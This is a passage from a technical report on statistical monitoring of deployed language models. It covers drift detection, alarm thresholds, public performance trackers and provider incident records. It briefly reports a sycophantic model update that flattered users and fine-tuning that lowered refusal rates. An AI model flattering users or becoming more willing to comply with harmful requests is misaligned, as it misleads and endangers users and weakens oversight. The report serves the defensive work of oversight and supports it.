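We can put this larger variance into the Brownian formula for CUSUM. In the earlier example, with an error of 2 points and a limit of 19.5, the average run length falls from 1,000 days to 479 for a correlation of 0.10, 196 for 0.25 and 59 for 0.50, nearly the same proportions as in the table. At a correlation of 0.25, raising the limit to 29.2 restores the 1,000 days but lengthens the mean delay after a 1-point shift from 31 days to 45. Part of the extra delay is unavoidable, since correlated readings carry less information. Mousavi and Reynolds reduce the rest with a CUSUM whose log-likelihood ratios account for the previous item.

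A threshold on single readings behaves in the opposite way. Positive correlation makes readings beyond the threshold cluster. Their overall share stays the same, so the clusters are further apart and the mean wait for the first is longer. Weiß, Steuer and colleagues (2017) show in *Guaranteed Conditional ARL Performance in the Presence of Autocorrelation* that an alarm with a limit on each side can therefore use slightly narrower limits for the same average run length of 370 readings.

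This seems to contradict a common warning that correlation makes limits too narrow. *The CHEWMA Chart*, on monitoring the air around cultural heritage, repeats the warning and adds that charts with a memory, such as CUSUM, are especially sensitive to correlation. For single readings, whether the limits are too narrow depends largely on how the operator estimates the spread. A common method uses the differences between successive readings, which are small when the readings are correlated. At a correlation of 0.75, this method gives half the true standard deviation. A threshold meant to lie three standard deviations above the baseline then lies only 1.5 above it, and 6.7% of readings exceed it.

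Estimating the spread from the readings avoids that bias, but the error is still large when the record is short. When Weiß and colleagues estimated the mean, spread and correlation from 100 readings, most of the resulting alarms had shorter run lengths than intended. They then simulated many artificial records to choose wider limits, so that only 10% of alarms should have run lengths shorter than intended. At a correlation of 0.8, the share was 35% with a version of this method that assumed independent readings and 16% with one that modelled the correlation.

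Another approach is to predict each reading from the previous ones and monitor the prediction errors, which should be independent. Larsen and colleagues point out that after a lasting shift, the first prediction error contains the whole shift, but later errors contain only part of it because the predictions adapt. In an AR(1) model, that part is the fraction $1-\rho$, or a quarter of the shift at a correlation of 0.75. An alarm that misses the first error therefore has to detect a much smaller signal. Their method searches a moving window for a large error followed by smaller ones. In simulations, it detected shifts about as fast as a CUSUM on prediction errors, but identified the right date for the change more often.

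### Telling a slow return from none

The variance of the difference between two readings $k$ days apart helps to separate the cases. For a level that wanders without return, it was $\sigma^2k + 2s_e^2$, where $s_e$ is now the reading error. For a reverting level it is

$$2s^2\left(1-e^{-\kappa k}\right) + 2s_e^2,$$

which starts with the same slope but levels off after a few return times. The table gives the part due to the level, in squared points, for a volatility of 0.5:

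| Gap between readings | No return | 1-year return | 30-day return | 7-day return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.56 | 1.11 |
| 30 days | 7.50 | 7.20 | 4.74 | 1.73 |
| 90 days | 22.50 | 19.94 | 7.13 | 1.75 |

A reading error of 2 points adds 8 to every entry. The columns differ most at long gaps, where a short record has the fewest independent differences. A 120-day record contains four non-overlapping 30-day gaps, and a variance estimated from four differences has a standard error of about 70% of its value. That is too imprecise to distinguish 4.74 from 7.50, even without reading error. A one-year return is practically undetectable at any gap that fits into the record.

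Unit-root tests use the record more efficiently. A *unit root* is the case $\rho = 1$, in which shocks never fade. The best-known test, which David Dickey and Wayne Fuller published in 1979, checks whether a metric tends to fall after high levels and rise after low ones. It assumes no such tendency and rejects that assumption only on strong evidence. Even with perfect readings, at the usual 5% level, the test detects a return only about one time in eight when the record covers five return times, about one time in three with ten, and almost nine times in ten with twenty. Twenty return times means about 600 days of data for a 30-day return and about 20 years for a one-year return. A failure to reject a unit root after four months is therefore hardly evidence that premise 1 is true.

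Reading error causes the opposite mistake. A reading that is too high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, which looks like a return to normal. With a volatility of 0.5 and an error of 2 points, successive changes in the readings have a correlation of −0.48 even though the level does not revert. The simple test would then usually find mean reversion where there is none. Versions of the test that include earlier changes reduce this problem, but they are somewhat less likely to detect real mean reversion.

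A single update can cause the opposite error in the test. If an update shifts the usual value of a reverting metric from 5% to 7%, the metric stops returning to 5% and its record resembles a random walk. Pierre Perron showed in 1989 that such breaks make unit-root tests fail to detect real reversion. An operator who knows the update dates can allow for a new usual value after each one, but this divides the record into even shorter pieces.

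Taking readings more often does not solve the problem. *Optimal change point detection in Gaussian processes* (Keshavarz, Scott and Nguyen, 2017) compares a record that grows longer with one that adds more readings within a fixed period. In the fixed period, neighbouring readings become almost identical, so the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of readings. For a level with a seven-day return time, 120 days of error-free readings determine the usual value about as well as nine independent readings would, whether they are taken daily or hourly. More frequent readings average out reading error, but only a longer record includes more returns to the usual value.

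## How the measured behaviour of deployed models has moved

Few people have measured the same deployed model often enough to check premise 1 against data. Their records contain sudden steps and a lot of sampling error. No record shows a clear steady trend or a level that wanders like Brownian motion, but all are too short or noisy to rule out slow wandering.

There is also reason to expect the level to move in steps. A deployed model's weights are normally fixed, so its level on a fixed set of questions can move only when something in or around the model changes, such as the weights, the system prompt, or the software and hardware that run it. Such changes usually happen at particular moments, and they would add up to something like Brownian motion only if they were frequent, small and independent.

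The best-known early evidence is a 2023 comparison by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. OpenAI had released the two models as separate versions, so the drop is a step between versions and does not establish how the behaviour of a single version changes over time.

### GPT-4o on one physics question

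Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested a single snapshot of GPT-4o, a dated version that developers can keep requesting by name. From 5 August to 31 October 2025, they gave it the same question ten times every three hours, with the same prompt and settings. The question comes from the German Physics Olympiad and offers four statements about how long two batteries can power two bulbs. The model earned a quarter of the marks for each statement it judged correctly. They collected 6,930 answers at 693 test times, with one interruption of about a day.

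The mean score was 63.2 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of a single answer was 26.0. A regression showed no significant trend (p = 0.303). With errors of this size, 88 days of data would usually be enough to detect a trend of 0.035 points a day or more. The faster drift in the running example, 0.05 points a day, would probably have shown up, but the slower drift of 0.01 points a day would not.

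The weekly averages stayed close to the overall mean. Each is based on about 560 answers, so sampling error alone gives it a standard error of 1.1 points. If the level had also wandered with the running example's volatility of 0.5, the weekly averages would typically have spread by about 2 points. The record is therefore some evidence against a volatility of 0.5, but a volatility of 0.1 would have been too small to detect.

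Tschisgale and Wulff's main claim is that the scores move in cycles. They broke the series down into waves and found six that stood out, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together these waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance and produced a swing of about 14 points between the highest and lowest scores. The proposed explanation is that providers save computing power at busy times, for example by sending requests to compressed versions of a model, and that demand follows a daily rhythm that differs between weekdays and weekends.

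The variance does not support this claim. A single answer has a variance of $26.0^2 = 676$ squared points, so an average of ten answers varies by 67.6 through chance alone. The six waves have a combined power of 13.9 squared points. If that is 20.3% of the total, the total variance is

$$\frac{13.9}{0.203} \approx 68.6.$$

Sampling error therefore explains almost all of the variance. It leaves about 1 squared point for real movement of the level, with a standard error of almost 4. If a real cycle had added 13.9 squared points to the sampling error, the total would have been about 80.

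The six waves are also about what noise would produce. The analysis tested each of 88 frequencies at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. In series with no cycles, four or five frequencies would pass on average, and six or more would pass roughly a quarter of the time. Four or five waves of this strength would appear to explain about 15% of the variance.

The periods do not fit the explanation very well either. There was no peak at 24 hours, but a daily rhythm that changes over the week can produce peaks at 21 and 28 hours instead. One peak was at 21.0 hours. The other was at 30.9 hours, almost two steps from the predicted 28 on the grid of frequencies that the analysis could distinguish.

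A constant level with sampling error describes this record best. A small cycle remains possible, and spreading tests evenly over a full week, as Tschisgale and Wulff recommend, takes little extra effort. They also cite earlier studies that did find changes. Tschisgale and other colleagues found different score distributions for physics solutions produced six weeks apart, and Gupta and colleagues found month-to-month changes in models that answered radiology questions. Comparing a few dates can show that something changed, but it cannot distinguish a single step from a wandering level.

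### Log probabilities from 189 endpoints

A more sensitive method uses the probabilities from which a model draws its words. Before producing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and requested one token in reply. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider, and the study covered ten providers.

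The log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because other requests processed at the same time and differences between machines affect the arithmetic. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compared averages over two adjacent windows of 24 readings each. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar a_i'$ are the mean log probabilities of token $i$ in the two windows, and $n$ is the number of tokens, the test statistic is

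$$S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left|\bar a_i-\bar a_i'\right|.$$

The alarm went off when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over the last 100 samples. A value of 1.0 is large because it means the log probabilities moved by 1 on average, and a move of 1 multiplies or divides a probability by 2.7. The 12-standard-deviation condition is less strict than it sounds because the standard deviation is estimated from little independent data, as 100 hourly samples cover only about four days.

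This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The rates differed widely between providers:

| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years of tracking | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
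| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have had about six changes, so finding none is unlikely to be luck. One of these endpoints was the physics study's GPT-4o snapshot, which Chauvin and colleagues tracked from June to December 2025. The lack of detected changes supports the conclusion that the snapshot did not change abruptly during the physics study. It is not evidence against a daily cycle, which would average out because each window covers a whole day.

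Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which anyone can host. Such models can be less stable than users might expect, because each host chooses its own software, hardware and numerical precision. The researchers asked four providers about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many real changes the rule missed.

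In this record, the measured behaviour moves in steps, but that finding depends partly on the alarm rule. The rule compares each day with the day before, so it cannot detect a slow trend. If every log probability drifted by 0.01 a day, the total change after four months would be about 1.2, yet $S$ would stay far below 1.0. The published charts provide a little evidence against a slow trend. For example, GPT-4.1's log probabilities fluctuated around stable averages over two weeks in August 2025.

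At 0.86 steps a year, premise 1 fails over the life of a typical model, because Brownian motion is a good approximation only after many steps. If steps come independently at that rate, an endpoint has a 42% chance of going a whole year without one, and averages fewer than two in two years. The mean delay could still be infinite without the Brownian approximation, since Sparre Andersen's theorem applies to any independent steps drawn from one symmetric continuous distribution, however rare they are. But the operator would then spend most of the delay waiting for the next update.

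A change in log probabilities does not always mean a change in behaviour. On one endpoint, the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens. The method can also miss faults that affect only a small share of requests. A test that sends 24 requests a day would encounter a fault affecting 0.8% of requests about once every five days.

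The method's main advantages are sensitivity and low cost. In experiments on small open models, it could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. These experiments used an ordinary significance test instead of the cruder field rule. At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking one endpoint hourly costs about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a test with 100 algebra questions. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the log probabilities it needs.

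*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require log probabilities, so it could extend this kind of record to many more models. The method looks for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. With random sampling turned down as far as possible, a tiny change in the model can break the tie and visibly change the output. The researchers tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

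### Daily scores on everyday tasks

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs about 105 short tests on models from seven companies. The tasks include naming birds in photographs, decoding ciphers and reading transit maps. A program marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the expected text. The published analysis covers 17 to 31 August 2026. Most models were tested every night, and five of the more expensive ones were tested less often.

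Scores fluctuated from day to day, and no model showed a consistent upward or downward trend. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, which averaged 73% and 72%, repeatedly swapped places. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that the fluctuations may reflect models getting better and worse after release.

Sampling error could explain most of this. If the 105 tests were independent draws at a success rate of 70%, a daily score would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The true error is smaller, because the tests are the same every day and a model passes some of them every time. But even with an error of 2 points, two models 1 point apart would often change places. The models with the largest fluctuations were DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which cannot process images and so took only about 35 tests. At their success rate of about 85%, the corresponding standard error is 6 points.

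Fifteen days is also too short a period to reveal anything but a steep trend. With daily errors of 4.5 points, the analysis would often miss a gain or loss of up to 0.75 points a day, about 10 points over the period. The record is as compatible with every drift and volatility in the running example as it is with a constant level.

A trial run in July 2026 may have detected a real change in a deployed model. GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July and scored lower on the 27th. On the 29th, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. The timing suggests a link, but sampling error alone would make a fall likely after an unusually high score, and OpenAI presented the change as an improvement. A lasting fall over many days would have been stronger evidence.

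The marking program was also strict enough to count a correct answer as wrong if the model included its reasoning against the instructions, as Anthropic's models often did. If an update made a model's answers slightly wordier, its score could drop sharply even though its knowledge and skill stayed the same. An operator who saw such a drop would have to read the answers to find out what had changed.

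### Coding agents

Other public trackers follow coding agents, which are models that work in a code base and run commands. MarginLab, an independent group, runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 programming tasks a day from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change must reach about 13.8 points to be significant at the 5% level over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points over 350 tasks and 2.3 points over 1,400.

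Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code and the best current model. The tracker therefore measures a product that changes under the same name. This is useful to customers, who use the product as it is on the day, but less useful for testing premise 1, because a change in the score may come from the model, the program around it or a switch to a new model.

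Brown published numbers from a similar tracker in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. Brown sells access to many models through a single service, and the post advertises it as protection against models that get worse, so the interpretation needs some care. For each version, the baseline was the median daily pass rate in the first 14 days after release:

| Agent | Model | Baseline pass rate |
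|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | about 54% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.7 | about 65% |
| Codex | GPT-5.3 Codex | about 58% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | about 54% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | about 56% |

If the tracker ran 50 tasks a day, like MarginLab's, each baseline has a standard error of a little over 2 points. The 11-point rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is then more than three standard errors of the difference, so it is probably real. The rate stayed near 65% for about a month, as expected after a step. The differences between the three models in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are small enough to be chance.

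Brown also reports a recent decline in Claude Code, to about 52% on the last day. At a true rate of 65%, a day with 50 tasks gives a result that low about once a month. If the whole last week had averaged 52%, the fall would be about five standard errors and hard to dismiss. Brown describes the week as a slide but gives a figure only for its last day. He advises ignoring a single bad day but taking a bad week seriously.

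### How long known faults lasted

Providers have published accounts of several episodes in which a model or product got worse. These accounts give more information about causes and dates than the daily scores do, but they contain few measurements.

Three faults overlapped at Anthropic in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different version that could handle much longer inputs. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's technical report, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed requests among servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

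Judging by the dates, the share of misdirected requests probably stayed low for 24 days and then rose sharply, rather than growing by about 0.6 points a day as a straight line from 0.8% to 16% would suggest. Extrapolating from the first 24 days would have given no warning of the rise. The early problem would also have been almost impossible to see in an overall score, because even if every misdirected request had failed, a success rate of 56% would have fallen by less than half a point.

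The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One was a wrong server setting that corrupted output. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other was a compiler error that disrupted the choice of the next token and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) mentions a separate fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours.

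Anthropic's three changes of March and April 2026 affected its coding products but not its API. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on 4 March and restored it on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude forgetful and repetitive, because it kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. The third change, an instruction to keep answers short, was in force from 16 to 20 April.

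The table adds the sycophantic GPT-4o update, with dates from OpenAI's account. Its last column gives the evidence that brought each problem to light.

| Change | In effect | Duration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sycophantic update | 24–29 April 2025 | 5 days | User feedback, internal signals |
| Anthropic, misdirected requests | 5 August – 4 September 2025 | 30 days | User reports |
| Anthropic, corrupted output | 25 August – 2 September 2025 | 8 days | User reports |
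| Anthropic, compiler error | From late August 2025 | Almost 2 weeks | User reports |
| Anthropic, lower reasoning effort | 4 March – 7 April 2026 | 34 days | User reports |
| Anthropic, deleted reasoning | 26 March – 10 April 2026 | 15 days | User reports |
| Anthropic, short answers | 16–20 April 2026 | 4 days | Broader tests |

All seven began at a definite time and ended with a repair or a reversal. In that sense, repairs act like mean reversion, with return times of days to weeks. But providers reverse only the changes they notice and dislike, and enough small, unnoticed changes could still add up to a random walk. The list is also biased, because it can't include faults that nobody found.

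### Time to detection and time to repair

A better alarm can shorten only the part of these durations before the provider recognised the problem, and that part varied a great deal.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behaviour. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. Detection took about two days from the end of the release, and repair took about two more.

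For the misdirected requests, almost all of the delay was in detecting the fault. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, dates the start of the investigation to the first week of September, about four weeks after the fault began. The company had fixed the fault by 4 September. Developers were already widely sharing examples of poor answers by late August, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

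Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Anthropic* (2025). A test that checks only whether a task succeeds will miss a mistake that the model later corrects. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults occurred. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

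The 34 days of reduced reasoning effort, by contrast, were spent deciding that the trade-off was wrong, with hardly any detection delay. Anthropic made the change on purpose and announced it inside the product, and its own tests had already shown slightly worse results in exchange for much faster answers. Users complained soon afterwards. The company first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default.

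Diagnosis accounted for much of the delay in the case of the deleted reasoning. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Code reviews and automated tests had all missed it. Anthropic withdrew the short-answer instruction as soon as a broader set of tests showed the 3% drop, so that repair took almost no time.

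The three changes of 2026 started and stopped at different times and affected different groups of users. Together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline, and at first Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. When only the total is visible, several temporary steps can look much like a wandering level.

Outside trackers would have struggled to detect these changes too. Suppose one of them had lowered the success rate on programming tasks by 3 percentage points. With 50 tasks a day and one false alarm per 1,000 days, the CUSUM formula gives a mean detection delay of about 39 days, longer than any of the three changes lasted. Brown's 95 days probably include March and early April 2026, but the post mentions no dip during the Opus 4.6 period.

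The delays in these episodes came from tests that were insensitive to the fault, complaints that were hard to interpret, and the time needed to find a cause or make a decision. No episode involved an operator waiting for a slowly drifting metric to reach a threshold.

### Behaviour that nobody has tracked in public

Almost all of these records concern capability or output probabilities. They contain no daily series of how often a deployed model complies with harmful requests, deceives users or flatters them. OpenAI's account of the sycophancy episode comes closest, but it gives no measurements of how sycophantic the model was before, during or after.

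A model's capability can stay stable while its other behaviour changes. In Kaplan's experiments, harmless fine-tuning lowered refusal rates by 19 to 31 points. Log probabilities are more informative, because a change to a model's weights usually affects its output on every prompt, even the single letter "x". The absence of alarms on those OpenAI endpoints is therefore evidence that their safety-relevant behaviour did not change drastically either. It is weaker evidence about small changes, because the alarm rule required a large shift.

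It is also weak evidence about ChatGPT, where OpenAI changes models under the same name. Between GPT-4o's launch there in May 2024 and the end of April 2025, the company released five major updates focused on personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small adjustments to the training process. That rate is much higher than the 0.86 changes a year across the tracked endpoints, and the updates were meant to alter behaviour that public trackers do not measure.

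System prompts can change behaviour on a consumer product even faster. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Tests of the same model through the developers' interface, with a different system prompt, could have missed all three.

The records are also short. The physics series covers three months and the log-probability series at most about six, whereas a unit-root test needs around 600 days to reliably detect a 30-day return to the mean. Public tracking often stops early because of cost or access. DailyBench tested five models four times a day and ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring replies of at least 16 tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token tests there,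 though not on OpenAI's own interface.

The providers could have much longer time series. OpenAI watched usage and internal signals in the days after the sycophantic update. Anthropic promised continuous monitoring after its faults in 2025, and in 2026 it added a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Neither company has published the resulting measurements as a time series, so outsiders cannot estimate the drift or volatility of a deployed product's compliance rate.

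## Setting a threshold when the drift is unknown

The public record does not show how fast a deployed model's compliance rate drifts, or whether it drifts at all. An operator can still choose a sensible threshold. The mean wait is no guide, since it depends on drifts too slow to measure, but the operator can calculate how likely the alarm is to be silent on particular dates after a harmful change. The procedure has four steps:

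1. Estimate the reading error and the volatility from a quiet period.
2. Name the smallest harmful step or drift, and the longest acceptable delay.
3. Compute the chance of silence after 30, 90 and 365 days.
4. Compare that chance with the acceptable delay, and adjust the threshold or the testing.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator asks a model 475 harmful questions a day and the model complies with 5% of them. If the answers are independent, the daily rate has a standard error of 1 percentage point and the weekly average has a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. The operator checks the weekly average against a provisional threshold of 8%.

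For the first step, the operator collects readings for 90 days without a known update and averages them in blocks of $w = 10$ days. If the level wanders without drift, the squared difference between neighbouring block averages has a mean of

$$\frac{2s^2}{w} + \frac{2}{3}\sigma^2 w.$$

Sampling error alone would give an average squared difference of 0.20 squared points. If the eight squared differences average 0.27, the excess of 0.07 implies a volatility of about 0.1. But eight differences are too few for a precise estimate. A constant level could easily produce an average this high, and a volatility of 0.3 would produce one this low about one time in twenty. The operator should therefore plan for any volatility up to 0.3.

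In the second step, the operator judges which changes would be harmful enough to catch, which no formula can decide. Here the operator wants to catch a step from 5% to 7%, or a drift of 0.03 percentage points a day, which adds 2.7 points in 90 days. The chance that the alarm has not fired within 90 days of such a change starting should be at most 10%.

For a drift, Huang's formula for the inverse Gaussian law gives the chance of silence. The table compares the provisional threshold with one at 6.5%:

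| Volatility | Drift (points a day) | 8%: 30 days | 8%: 90 days | 8%: 365 days | 6.5%: 30 days | 6.5%: 90 days | 6.5%: 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 100% | 56% | 0% | 82% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 83% | 37% | 3% | 45% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 99% | 89% | 57% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 93% | 71% | 40% | 64% | 40% | 21% |

The 8% threshold fails. It also does badly on the step, because at a constant level of 7% the weekly average exceeds 8% in only about 1.2% of weeks. In 54% of cases, the alarm still has not gone off after a year. With a threshold of 6.5%, the alarm has an 87% chance of going off in the first full week after the step.

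For the drift, 6.5% meets the target if the volatility is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3. These figures also assume that the operator sees the level itself at every instant. The readings in a weekly average are about three days old, and the next check is half a week away on average, so each delay is about a week longer. That raises the 6% to about 9%.

A threshold of 6% would meet the target, without the extra week, even at a volatility of 0.3. But at that threshold and volatility, a level with no drift would set off the alarm within a year in 86% of cases. The operator might reasonably stay at 6.5% and rely on a full re-evaluation every 90 days to catch the changes that the alarm misses.

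### What a closer threshold costs

Moving the threshold from 8% to 6.5% halves the distance $a$. Without drift, the wait scales with $(a/\sigma)^2$, so it falls to a quarter. At a volatility of 0.1, the median wait falls from 5.4 years to 1.4. If drift dominates, the wait is close to $a/\mu$, so it only halves, from 100 days to 50. The wait also becomes harder to predict, because halving $a$ halves $a\mu/\sigma^2$, which measures how far the trend outweighs random movement.

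Alarms also come sooner when the level moves randomly with no drift. At a volatility of 0.1, the chance of an alarm within a year rises from 12% to 43%. If the random movement comes from the judge, all of these alarms are false.

Sampling error is a separate source of false alarms, and these can increase much faster. The 6.5% threshold is about four standard errors of a weekly average above the baseline, so sampling error alone almost never triggers an alarm. If the operator applied the same threshold to daily readings, it would be only 1.5 standard errors above the baseline and would give a false alarm about every 15 days. To halve the distance between the baseline and the threshold while keeping the same number of standard errors, the operator needs four times as many answers. The larger sample does not reduce errors that all the answers share.

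Using two thresholds eases the trade-off. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes a warning threshold and a higher action threshold for medical AI. In the example, a reading above 6.5% could prompt the operator to have the judge rescore a fixed set of answers, which takes little effort, and a reading above 8% could lead to restrictions on the model. The lower alarm can then go off fairly often without much disruption.

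### Several metrics at once

An operator who follows several metrics can act on whichever alarm rings first. If $k$ driftless metrics move independently, with the same distance and volatility, the chance that all of them are silent is the product of the separate chances. For large $t$,

$$P(\text{all silent at } t) \approx \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi t}}\right)^{k},$$

which falls as $t^{-k/2}$. The area under this curve grows without limit for one metric, as before, and also for two, though only as $\log t$, so the mean wait for the first alarm is infinite in both cases. From three metrics on, the mean is finite. For exactly three it is about $1.52\,(a/\sigma)^2$. With each threshold 1.5 points away and a volatility of 0.1, the waits are:

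| Metrics | Median wait for the first alarm | Mean wait | All silent after 1 year | All silent after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 days | infinite | 57% | 20% |
| 2 | 203 days | infinite | 32% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 141 days | 341 days | 18% | 0.8% |

Adding a second metric shortens the median delay far more than adding a third, but the mean delay becomes finite only with the third. As with the two-sided alarm, the compliance alarm itself does not go off any sooner.

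Correlation changes these results. Suppose the movements of two metrics have correlation $\rho$, and multiply the two remaining distances to the thresholds. The product starts at $a^2$, changes by $\rho\sigma^2$ a day on average, and is zero when the first alarm rings. If $\rho$ is negative, it follows that

$$E[T] = \frac{a^2}{|\rho|\,\sigma^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is zero or positive, the product has no tendency to fall and the mean wait is infinite. A correlation of −1 gives $a^2/\sigma^2$, the result for an alarm on both sides of a single metric. Compliance with harmful requests and refusal of legitimate ones may well be negatively correlated, since a more cautious model does less of the first and more of the second. At a correlation of −0.5, the mean wait for an alarm on a rise in either metric would be 450 days.

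Positive correlation is probably more common, because one update or one judge can move many metrics together. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that neither of two metrics has raised an alarm by time $t$ falls as $t^{-3/4}$ instead of $t^{-1}$. If every pair among three metrics has that correlation, the mean delay is infinite again, and a fourth metric is needed to make it finite. This follows from a problem about predators that chase a prey along a line, all moving at random. Maury Bramson and David Griffeath showed in 1991 that the mean time to capture is infinite for up to three predators on the same side of the prey, and Jesse Ratzkin and Andrejs Treibergs proved in 2009 that it is finite for four. If the metrics are perfectly correlated, adding more of them does not shorten the delay.

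Adding metrics also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the wandering is harmless, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year rises from 43% with one metric to 68% with two and 82% with three. To bring the chance for three metrics back to 43%, the operator must move each threshold from 1.5 to 2.6 points away. If just one of the metrics then drifts by 0.03 points a day, it takes 87 days to reach its threshold instead of 50. Extra metrics are therefore more useful for covering different kinds of failure than for detecting a single kind sooner.

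### Re-evaluation on fixed dates

A full re-evaluation every $D$ days, whether or not an alarm has rung, limits the delay without any assumption about drift or volatility. If it always detects a harmful change, the delay is at most $D$ plus the time the tests take. If it detects the change with probability $p$ and the change comes at a random time, the mean delay is

$$\frac{D}{2} + D\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

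With $D = 90$ and $p = 0.8$, this is about 68 days. No single re-evaluation will detect a very slow drift, but such a drift does little harm in the meantime. At 0.001 points a day, the level moves by 0.09 points between two re-evaluations and takes eight years to rise from 5% to 8%.

The operator can choose the re-evaluation interval $D$ based on the harm that would accumulate before detection. If a drift of $\mu$ begins just after one re-evaluation and the next one detects it, the excess compliance totals $\mu D^2/2$, or about 122 percentage-point-days for a drift of 0.03 percentage points per day and an interval of 90 days. Halving the interval cuts this total to a quarter, but only halves the excess from a sudden step.

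The main objection to re-evaluations is their cost. If the model rarely changes, most of them will find nothing, and the same money would buy more questions for the daily test. Re-evaluations also produce false alarms. With four a year and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, 19% of years would have at least one. A re-evaluation that repeats the daily questions with the same judge would also miss whatever the alarm misses, as the release tests for a GPT-4o update missed its sycophancy.

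That last objection supports using different tests. A re-evaluation can include expert testers, new questions and fresh human labels, which are too expensive to use every day. This is a strong reason to re-evaluate on fixed dates, because every other part of the procedure depends on a metric that someone chose in advance.

### Checks after each update

Since the documented faults began at definite moments, an operator can also test right after every known update. At the average rate of suspected changes across the tracked endpoints, 0.86 a year, this would require fewer tests than quarterly re-evaluation and find most changes sooner.

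US rules for medical devices already tie some checks to planned changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes "predetermined change control plans", which let a manufacturer make certain planned changes without a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), provided the device remains safe and effective. The plan includes performance requirements for the changes.

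Testing only after known updates can miss changes, because providers do not announce every change and some happen outside the model. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system whose recall rate (the share of women called back for further tests) tripled after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI model had not changed. A team that tested only after model updates would have had no reason to test then. Checks after updates can therefore supplement tests on fixed dates but not replace them.

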